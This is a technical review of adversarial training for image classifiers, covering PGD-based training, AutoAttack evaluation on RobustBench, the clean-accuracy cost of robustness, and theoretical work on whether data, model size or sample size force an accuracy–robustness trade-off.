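# The accuracy–robustness trade-off in adversarial training, and whether TRADES can be combined with better attacks

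## What is adversarial training, and how much clean accuracy does it cost?

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, on inputs that an attack has altered to make the model fail. It is the most common defence against adversarial examples, which are images that a classifier misclassifies because of changes so small that a person would hardly notice them. Networks trained this way are much harder to fool, but they usually make more mistakes on ordinary images. Researchers call this the accuracy–robustness trade-off.

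Clean accuracy, also called "standard" or "natural" accuracy, is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack that can change each image by no more than a stated amount. An ordinary network has high clean accuracy but no robust accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, includes one for comparison. That network correctly classifies 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, but 0.0% of them after a strong attack.

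### Adversarial examples and threat models

Suppose a classifier $f$ gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest one, and suppose it correctly puts the image $x$ in class $y$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example as an input $x'$ that meets three conditions:

$$\arg\max_k f_k(x') \neq y, \qquad d(x, x') \le \epsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^n.$$

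The classifier misclassifies $x'$, $x'$ is close to $x$, and $x'$ is still an image, with $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1. The distance $d$ and the perturbation radius $\epsilon$ make up the threat model, which specifies what the attacker may do.

Most work measures the size of a perturbation $\delta = x' - x$ with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. The usual ℓ∞ radius on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so the attacker may shift every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 levels on the 0–255 scale. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and its usual radius is 0.5. This limit applies to the image as a whole, so the attacker may change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. The ℓ∞ radius allows perturbations of much greater Euclidean length. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and shifting all of them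 by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74, about three and a half times the ℓ2 radius.

In *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) take these radii from earlier work, where they were chosen so that the correct label should stay the same anywhere within the radius. They also assume a white-box attacker, one who knows the network completely. They concede that robustness to such small changes is necessary but not sufficient, since a real attacker could also rotate an image or change its colours.

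### One step of PGD-AT

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the version of adversarial training on which most later work builds. They wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L$ for the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation of each image that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is training, which finds weights that keep this worst-case loss low.

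Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the radius and repeats one update:

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{proj}_\epsilon\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(\theta, x + \delta^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The sign keeps only the direction, so every value moves by the full step size $\alpha$. Under ℓ∞, the projection then clips any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original. For example, if $\alpha$ is 2/255 and $\epsilon$ is 8/255, a pixel value already 7/255 above its original, with a positive gradient, moves to 9/255 above it and is clipped back to 8/255 above it.

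In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 robust networks with settings typical of the field. A basic training step starts with a batch of 128 labelled images. The procedure holds the weights fixed and runs ten PGD updates on each image to produce an altered copy with a high loss. It then treats the perturbation as a constant, computes the cross-entropy between the network's prediction for the altered copy and the original label, and takes one gradient step on the weights to lower that loss. The unaltered image is only the attack's starting point and does not enter the loss. The weights are slightly different for the next batch, so the search starts afresh. Each PGD update needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so the whole step takes roughly eleven times as much computation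 as a step of ordinary training.

Mądry and colleagues use Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, to justify why a weight update computed at one perturbed point should lower the worst-case loss. For a smooth loss, the theorem implies that the gradient taken at the exact inner maximum gives a descent direction for the outer problem. Real networks meet neither assumption, because their loss has kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. The argument therefore rests on the experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily over training.

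The number of attack steps also matters. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single large step, and Mądry and colleagues found that, at large radii, networks trained on it overfit to its perturbations and had no robustness to PGD. Gowal and colleagues warn that using fewer than seven steps often leads to gradient masking, in which misleading gradients make a network look robust when it isn't. They found no significant gain from using more than ten.

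### Datasets and networks

Four image collections recur in this literature:

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images in 100 classes, so only a tenth as many examples per class.
- Tiny ImageNet is a cut-down ImageNet with 200 classes and 64×64 images.
- ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes; the usual ℓ∞ radius there is 4/255.

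Most of the networks are ResNets, convolutional networks in which shortcut connections add a block's input to its output. ResNet-18 has 18 layers. WideResNets (WRNs) have more channels per layer, and their names give their depth and width. WRN-28-10 is 28 layers deep and ten times as wide as the base design, with 36 million parameters. WRN-70-16 has 267 million parameters.

Network size matters more for robust training than for ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks could classify images accurately after ordinary training, but predicted the same class for every image when trained against PGD. A ResNet with layers ten times wider than usual reached 95.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 87.3% with PGD-AT. The PGD-AT model classified 45.8% of the test images correctly under PGD with 20 steps (PGD-20).

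### Measuring robustness

That 45.8% is an upper bound, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. A weak attack therefore makes a network look more robust than it is. PGD-20 was the usual test for years, and Croce and Hein found two reasons why it can fail badly. The first is its fixed step size, which somebody has to choose. If the choice is poor, the loss levels off early and extra steps do not help. The second is the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant leaves its decisions unchanged, but it moves the probability of the predicted class to almost exactly 1 and the gradient to almost exactly 0, so PGD has no direction to follow. When Croce and Hein divided the scores of one such network by a constant, the same attack began to work.

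Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy, a PGD that starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted form of the difference-of-logits-ratio loss.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class.
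- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all and so is not misled by gradient masking.

The untargeted form of the ratio loss shows how it avoids the scaling problem. As long as the network still classifies the image correctly, the loss depends only on the three highest class scores, $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge s_3$, and equals

$$-\frac{s_1 - s_2}{s_1 - s_3}.$$

The attack raises this value towards zero by narrowing the gap between the scores of the correct class and the runner-up. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't help a defence, because the constant cancels between the numerator and denominator.

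Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with deterministic predictions. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, and the drop exceeded ten points for 13 of them. The drop was fairly small for plain PGD-AT, with the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues going from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. A model trained with TRADES, a loss that weighs clean error against robust error, went from 56.43% to 53.08%. One other defence fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. Gaps of this size can easily reverse a ranking, so a PGD-20 figure for one method can't be reliably compared with an AutoAttack figure for another.

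RobustBench applies AutoAttack to every model on its leaderboard. It excludes networks with zero gradients, random outputs or an optimisation loop at prediction time, features that tend to make attacks harder without making the network more robust. Because AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, RobustBench also lists the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has found. On CIFAR-10, a network with an added operation called MeanSparse has 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the highest figure in the ℓ∞ track, but an attack adapted to it lowered that to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks it second.

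*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects to this setup because AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of its adversarial examples. This is a fair objection if the question is whether such attacks would get through in practice. It has less force for comparing two training methods, because the comparison depends on both networks facing the same strong attack.

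### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust training usually report the clean and robust accuracy of their own network and compare them with those of other robust networks. What an ordinary network would have scored is often missing. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, filled the gap in July 2026 for all 186 adversarially trained models that he took from RobustBench. He subtracted an ordinary model's clean accuracy from the robust model's, using several choices of ordinary model. The mean differences, in percentage points, are these:

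| Track | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to same architecture | Same, exact matches only | Gap to best ordinary model | Top ten robust models: gap to best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −7.59 | −7.92 | −12.01 | −5.85 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −3.50 | −4.04 | −7.71 | −5.70 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −17.47 | −13.96 | −29.47 | −21.21 |
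| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −8.52 | −8.52 | −17.88 | −13.06 |

Someone deploying a classifier cares about the gap to the best ordinary model, because they could use that model instead, such as the 99.50% network on CIFAR-10. But much of that gap has nothing to do with adversarial training, because the best ordinary models also have different architectures and sometimes far more pretraining data. The gap to an ordinary model with the same architecture comes closer to measuring the effect of changing the training while keeping the network. It is about two thirds of the gap to the best model on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, and a little under half on ImageNet.

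The architectures don't always match exactly, though. Bunzel found a reference accuracy for 184 of the models, but 94 of these are proxies from related networks, used because nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact architecture. All the proxies are on the CIFAR tracks, where they make up 94 of 154 references; the ImageNet matches are all exact. For WRN-70-16, which is common among the leading robust methods, he uses the 95.34% accuracy of the much smaller WRN-40-8. That is below the 96.0% he uses for WRN-28-10, so it probably understates the ordinary accuracy of WRN-70-16, and therefore the accuracy lost to adversarial training. The exact matches alone give similar gaps on CIFAR-10 and a smaller one on CIFAR-100, but the CIFAR-100 figure is based on ten models.

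The training recipes also differ. Many robust models were trained on extra real or synthetic images, while the ordinary CIFAR references come from the original architecture papers and public code collections. For ImageNet, Bunzel chose older published weights over newer ones trained with an improved recipe. Both choices make the robust models look better by comparison. Including broken defences in the average has the same effect. Four of the 98 models in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track have a robust accuracy of 1.35% or less, and they kept their clean accuracy at around 90% partly because they never became robust. However, one small network built for provable guarantees has a clean accuracy of only 44.73%, and it alone adds almost half a point to the mean gap to the best model.

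Some captions in *VanillaBench* also contradict its tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the tables give a mean of 87.49%. The tables are the better source because they are consistent with the entries for individual models on RobustBench.

Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 ten times using plain PGD-AT with no extra data. Mean clean accuracy was 84.85%, with 50.80% robust accuracy under a mixture of AutoAttack's Auto-PGD and another strong attack. That clean accuracy is 10 points below the ordinary WRN-28-10 on RobustBench and 11 points below Bunzel's reference. I suspect these gaps are closer to the accuracy lost to PGD-AT itself than the 7.59-point average is, because the average also reflects the benefits of better data and larger networks.

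The ten most robust models in each track also have above-average accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, their mean clean accuracy is 93.65%, six points above the track mean, and their accuracy under AutoAttack is 67% to 75%, against a track mean of 53.44%. Two of the ten are ensembles that combine a robust network with an ordinary one, which raises clean accuracy slightly, and most of the others used tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic training images. So across published models the two accuracies can rise together, and the loss of clean accuracy per point of robustness is not fixed. The newest of these models dates from 2024, and none of the 186 reaches the clean accuracy of the median ordinary model on the public leaderboard for its dataset.

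## Can the data themselves force a choice between accuracy and robustness?

Adversarially trained classifiers may lose accuracy on clean images because a small perturbation can reverse the patterns that best predict an image's class. A robust classifier would have to ignore those patterns, which would make it less accurate even with more data or a better training method. This has been proved for some artificial distributions, but it is much less clear whether it is true of photographs.

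### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple example. A label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier has to guess it from $d+1$ numbers, or features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}, \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

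The first feature is strong and agrees with the label with probability $p$. Each of the others is mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean only a small distance $\eta$ from zero, on the label's side. Suppose $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d} = 0.03$. The sign of a single weak feature then matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

Averaging makes the weak features useful. Their average still has a mean of 0.03 in the label's direction, but its standard deviation falls to $1/\sqrt{d} = 0.01$. This puts the mean three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone.

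Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to $\epsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$. If the label is +1, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from every weak feature; if it is −1, the attacker adds 0.06. Each shift is tiny compared with the noise, but they all push the average of the weak features in the same direction. The mean of that average is now 0.03 on the wrong side of zero, and the accuracy of a classifier that uses it drops to 0.13%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so no attack with $\epsilon$ below 1 can change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature has 95% clean and robust accuracy.

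The most accurate classifier possible, which combines the two kinds of evidence by Bayes' rule, is still vulnerable to this attack. It gets 99.95% of clean inputs right but at most about 0.6% of attacked ones.

Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every classifier. Let $\delta$ now stand for the clean error rate instead of a perturbation. A classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

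$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an ℓ∞ attacker with $\epsilon \ge 2\eta$. For $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19. Clean accuracy of 99% therefore caps robust accuracy at 19%, and clean accuracy of 96% caps it at 76%. At 95% the cap is also 95%, which the strong feature attains, so the bound is tight there.

In the proof, the attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes errors on only 1% of inputs, while the strong feature is misleading on 5%. Even if all its errors fall within that 5%, it must get four fifths of those inputs right, which requires following the weak features against the strong one. When the other 95% are attacked, their strong feature still points to the true label but their weak features point away from it, so they look just like clean inputs of the opposite class with a misleading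 strong feature. The classifier therefore gets four fifths of them wrong. It also gets the attacked versions of the original 5% wrong, because every feature now points to the wrong class. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

The cap constrains only classifiers that are more accurate than the strong feature. If $p$ were 1, the strong feature would give perfect clean and robust accuracy, and there would be no trade-off. The size of the attack also matters. With $\epsilon = 0.015$, a quarter of the size above, the average moves only halfway to zero and still predicts the correct label 93.3% of the time.

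Tsipras and colleagues studied a soft-margin support vector machine, which is a linear classifier. They showed that when $\eta \ge 4/\sqrt{d}$ and $p \le 0.975$, minimising the ordinary loss gives over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the adversarial loss sets the weights on all the weak features to zero, and both accuracies become $p$. These results assume complete knowledge of the distribution, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the lost clean accuracy.

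*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that a shift of $2\eta$ does not produce proper adversarial examples under the paper's own definition. The objection has merit, because someone who knew the distribution but not about the attack would conclude that an attacked input probably came from the other class. The construction still counts the original label as correct. That convention is easier to defend for photographs, because a person still sees the same object after a small perturbation. But the analogy with photographs holds only if the strong feature stands for what people see in an image and the weak features stand for predictive patterns that people miss.

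### Predictive patterns that people miss

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such patterns in real images. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled ±1, a feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after the worst allowed perturbation of each image:

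$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature has a positive correlation with the label that an attack can remove or reverse. In the example above, the attack lowers the strong feature's correlation from 0.9 to 0.84 and each weak feature's from 0.03 to −0.03. Ordinary training does not favor either kind of feature, since both reduce the loss.

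Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to separate them. They first trained a ResNet-50 adversarially on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, then used it to build a "robust" dataset. For each training image, they picked another image at random and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations in the robust network's last hidden layer as the first image did. They gave the result the first image's label. Features that the robust network uses still predict the label in this dataset. Any other pattern comes from the randomly chosen image and should not predict the label.

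They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without any attack. As a control, they built a "non-robust" dataset by the same procedure from an ordinary network. Accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images was as follows:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
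| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, "robust" dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, "non-robust" dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing the data alone can produce some robustness. The network trained on the "robust" dataset is still far less robust than the adversarially trained one. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this partly to the difference between the altered images and real test images. They attacked such a network with up to 2,500 PGD steps and found that the extra steps reduced its accuracy only slightly, but these experiments predate AutoAttack.

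Their second experiment tests more directly whether non-robust features are useful. They perturbed each training image, within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, so that an ordinary network would assign it to a target class, and then relabelled the image as that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to people might be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these relabelled pictures classified 63.3% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the targets were random and 43.7% when the target was always the next class in the list, compared with 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% after training on the original images.

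The perturbations must therefore contain information about the target class that carries over to ordinary images. This would also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target dataset, and those that learned more from it were also more vulnerable to adversarial examples made for the original network.

In a 2019 reply to Ilyas and colleagues, Gabriel Goh argued that the perturbations might also add faint traces of the target class's robust features. He found that this leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random-target experiment. Leakage explains the fixed-target result poorly, because in that experiment each kind of visible object is consistently labeled as the same wrong class, so a network that learned from the objects would do worse than chance on the test images. For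 the same reason, the 43.7% accuracy may understate how predictive the non-robust features are.

Goh also pointed out that the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature is loose, because a robust feature mixed with a useless fragile one could meet it. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but answer that networks trained on the relabelled images would not have generalised if all non-robust features were such mixtures.

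Preetum Nakkiran's objection limits the theory more. He constructed adversarial examples that exploit no useful features. They do not transfer between networks, and a network trained on them learns nothing that generalises. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights. They are a problem for any account that explains vulnerability from the data alone. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) attributes such an account to Ilyas and colleagues, but they claim only that non-robust features are one cause and allow for others. The distinction between bugs and non-robust features matters for the trade-off because a network loses predictive information when it stops using a non-robust feature, but not when training removes a blind spot.

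### Gaussian mixtures: when the loss is zero

The example with one strong feature shows that a trade-off can exist. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) covers a broader family of distributions and helps to identify when the loss is exactly zero. It studies a transformer with simplified, linear attention. The network receives $N$ labelled examples of a new two-class task and then predicts the label of one more input without changing its weights. The attacker may alter only that last input.

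In each task, the two classes are Gaussian clouds centred at $U\mu$ and $-U\mu$. The rotation $U$ is random and changes from task to task, while the vector $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$, which describes the noise before rotation, stay the same. The main theorem assumes that:

- $\mu$ is not zero, and there is some noise in every direction.
- The attacker's ℓ2 radius $R$ is smaller than the length of $\mu$, so an attack can't cancel the difference between the classes.
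- The transformer has at least $r$ layers, where $r$ is the number of distinct noise levels among the directions in which the classes differ. Formally, $r$ counts the distinct eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ whose eigenspaces contain part of $\mu$.
- The loss is smooth, strictly decreasing and strictly convex, with bounded first and second derivatives, as the logistic loss is.

Kumano proves that a transformer whose weights minimise the adversarial training loss over $T$ tasks has a robust error within order $1/\sqrt{T} + 1/N$ of the lowest any classifier could achieve. As $T$ and $N$ grow, any remaining loss of clean accuracy comes from the distribution and the attacker's radius rather than from a shortage of data or a poor choice of classifier.

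The best classifiers here are linear, and their weights before rotation have simple formulas:

$$w_{\text{clean}} = \Sigma^{-1}\mu, \qquad w_{\text{robust}} = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \text{where } \tau\,\|(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\|_2 = R.$$

Kumano notes that closely related formulas were already known. If the noise in each feature is independent, with variance $\lambda_i$, the clean classifier gives feature $i$ the weight $\mu_i/\lambda_i$ and the robust one gives it $\mu_i/(\lambda_i+\tau)$. The clean classifier therefore relies heavily on features with little noise, even when the classes differ only slightly in those features. Adding $\tau$ reduces that reliance, which makes the classifier more robust because an attacker can easily remove a small difference.

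For two features with $\mu = (2, 0.2)$ and variances 1 and 0.01, the clean classifier has weights 2 and 20 and a clean accuracy of 99.8%. An attacker with a radius of about 1.02 reduces its accuracy to almost zero. For that radius, $\tau$ is 1 and the robust weights are 1 and about 0.2. The robust classifier gets 97.9% of clean inputs and 84.1% of attacked inputs right. If both variances were 1, the clean weights would be 2 and 0.2, and the robust weights would be proportional to them. The two classifiers would then make identical decisions, so robustness would not reduce clean accuracy.

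In general, if $R = 0$ or $r = 1$, the two sets of weights are proportional and no clean accuracy is lost. If $R > 0$ and $r \ge 2$, they point in different directions and the loss of clean accuracy is a positive constant that depends on $\mu$, $\Sigma$ and $R$ and doesn't shrink with more data. Kumano states this result for the reverse case, the excess robust error of an ordinarily trained transformer. It carries over to clean accuracy because only $w_{\text{clean}}$ and its positive multiples are optimal among linear classifiers on clean inputs. He separately proves that the trade-off can persist with infinitely many tasks and examples.

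In his simulations with $r = 10$ and 1,000 training tasks, adversarial training began to reduce clean accuracy as the number of examples per task grew. With ten examples, ordinary and adversarial training gave nearly the same clean accuracy, 84.6% and 84.8%. With 1,000 examples, ordinary training reached 98.4% clean accuracy and 45.1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training reached 94.0% and 77.6%. These robust accuracies don't depend on the strength of an attack algorithm, because the worst perturbation of a linear classifier has an exact formula. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were few and stopped helping as they became plentiful.

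### Do natural images resemble these constructions?

The closest match to the theory is an experiment in which Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell the digit 5 from the digit 7 in MNIST, treating each pixel as a feature. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels with almost no correlation with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by $\epsilon$. They then used ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels and found that adding weaker ones raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, as the theory predicts. The experiment covered only linear classifiers on two digits, and the researchers note that with limited data some of the weakest correlations could be noise.

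The evidence for deep networks is less direct. Tsipras and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 at several ℓ∞ radii, and clean accuracy fell from 92.20% with ordinary training to 89.64% at 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. On MNIST, a radius of 0.1 did not reduce clean accuracy, which was 99.36% compared with 99.31% for ordinary training. The drop on CIFAR-10 is what the theory predicts, because a larger radius turns more features into non-robust ones. But a larger radius also makes the training problem harder, which could lower clean accuracy by itself.

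Kumano's experiments on photographs leave the same ambiguity. He trained six-layer transformers with standard attention on two-class tasks. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy was 77.4% after ordinary training and 67.0% after adversarial training. On Caltech-256, it was 78.0% and 74.6%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. The attacks altered a compressed representation of each image instead of its pixels, and these images may not follow the Gaussian model.

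The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is stronger evidence that photographs contain useful, non-robust features. But the presence of such features isn't enough to create a trade-off. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution on which ordinary training relies on them, yet robust training finds a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy. The data force a choice only if the robust features are also insufficient by themselves, as they are when $p$ is below 1.

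People recognise objects accurately despite small perturbations, but Tsipras and colleagues argue that this doesn't prove robust features are sufficient, because people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) concludes instead that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification, partly because test images of different classes lie far apart. This separation can't rule out the mechanism of Tsipras and colleagues, however, since samples from their distribution also lie far apart. With 10,000 weak features, two inputs with opposite labels almost always differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, while the attack moves each feature by only 0.06.

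Real robust networks also differ from the best robust classifier in the one-strong-feature example, whose clean and robust accuracies are equal. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT, for example, its robust accuracy was only about half its clean accuracy. The Gaussian mixtures allow such a gap because their features range from fragile to sturdy, but imperfect training can also produce one.

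For CIFAR-10, the answer depends on the highest accuracy a classifier can reach if no perturbation of 8/255 can change its decisions. That accuracy appears to be at least about 73%, which is the robust accuracy of the leading networks on RobustBench under the strongest known attacks. The data force a trade-off only if the maximum is below the accuracy of the best ordinary classifiers, and none of these experiments puts an upper limit on it.

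## Could the loss come from limited data, limited models or the training method instead?

If a classifier of photographs can be both accurate and robust, something else must explain why adversarial training doesn't produce one. The training set may be too small, the networks may be unable to represent the right function, or training may arrive at the wrong function among the many that fit the data.

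### How far apart the classes are

If two images with different labels lie less than 2ε apart, an attacker can move both to the same point between them, and no classifier can be robust on both. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, looked for such pairs in four datasets by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest distances were these:

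| Dataset | 2ε | Between two training images | Between a test and a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine classes) | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

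Yang and colleagues then prove that a perfect robust classifier is possible if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose any two possible images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. Let $D_i(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest possible image of class $i$, and let the classifier choose the class with the smallest $D_i(x)$. For an unaltered image of class $y$, $D_y$ is 0 and every other distance is at least $2r$. Moving the image by $r$ changes each distance by at most $r$, so the correct class is still at least as close as any other. With the CIFAR-10 figures, an attack of size 0.031 leaves the correct class at most 0.031 away and the others at least 0.181 away. The scores $D_i(x)/r$ are also locally smooth, or Lipschitz, so a small change to the image changes them only by a limited amount.

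Building this classifier requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, but a training set contains only a sample of them. A new picture of a dog may be closer, pixel by pixel, to a training picture of a cat than to any training picture of a dog. The proof doesn't show how to find the right function from the sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples rather than the underlying distribution, but argue that close pairs must at least be too rare to appear in the test sets. Samples can also lie far apart in a distribution with a proven trade-off, as the previous section explained.

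To check that a real network could represent such a function, they trained a WRN-40-10 with access to the CIFAR-10 test images. It classified 100.00% of them correctly, and 99.99% under attack. The network is therefore large enough to fit these images robustly, which rules out one kind of capacity problem. But it could have memorised them, so the result doesn't show that a network of this size can be robust on new images.

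When trained with PGD-AT without the test images, the same architecture reached 99.84% clean accuracy on the training set and 83.51% on the test set. Ordinary training reached 93.81% clean test accuracy. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the PGD-AT network's accuracy was about 93% on the training set and 43.51% on the test set. The network therefore fits its training images well, and most of its errors are on new images.

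Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the gap between training and test accuracy with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. For the most robust TRADES network on CIFAR-10, the gap in robust accuracy fell from 42.65 to 26.49 points, and robust test accuracy rose from 48.58% to 52.32%. Clean test accuracy rose only from 84.46% to 84.69%, still nine points below ordinary training. On SVHN, dropout raised a TRADES network's clean accuracy more, from 91.85% to 94.10%, compared with 96.66% for ordinary training with dropout. These are single runs under a fairly weak attack. They suggest that poor generalisation explains much of the missing robustness, but dropout recovered very little of the lost clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

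### Robustness needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, show why a training set can be large enough for accuracy but too small for robustness. In their Gaussian model, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 and an input with $d$ features follows

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\theta^*, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta^*\|_2 = \sqrt{d}, \qquad \sigma \le c\,d^{1/4}.$$

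The learner has to estimate the unknown vector $\theta^*$ from labelled examples. A single example $(x, y)$ is enough for a clean error of at most 1%, with high probability, if the learner uses $w = yx$ as the weights of a linear classifier.

When $d = 10{,}000$, every entry of $\theta^*$ is +1 or −1, and $\sigma = 5$, each weight learned from one example is mostly noise. The noise largely cancels over 10,000 features, so the classifier is still over 99.9% accurate. An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25 can push every feature against its weight, including the part of the weight that is only noise. These pushes add up, and accuracy falls to about 50%. Averaging $yx$ over 25 examples cuts the noise in the weights to a fifth, and the classifier is then almost perfect even under the attack.

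Schmidt and colleagues prove that a number of examples proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ is enough for 1% robust error, for radii $\epsilon$ between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$. They also prove that every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half if $\theta^*$ is random, $\sigma$ is of order $d^{1/4}$ and there are fewer examples than a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$. A larger network or a different training method can't overcome this limit, because the examples don't contain enough information about $\theta^*$.

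However, the gap depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also study a model in which every feature is +1 or −1. If $\epsilon$ is below 1, replacing each attacked feature by its sign restores the original input, so one example is again enough for a robust classifier. On MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, a fixed thresholding layer based on the same idea greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

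They then trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Reaching a given robust accuracy always took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

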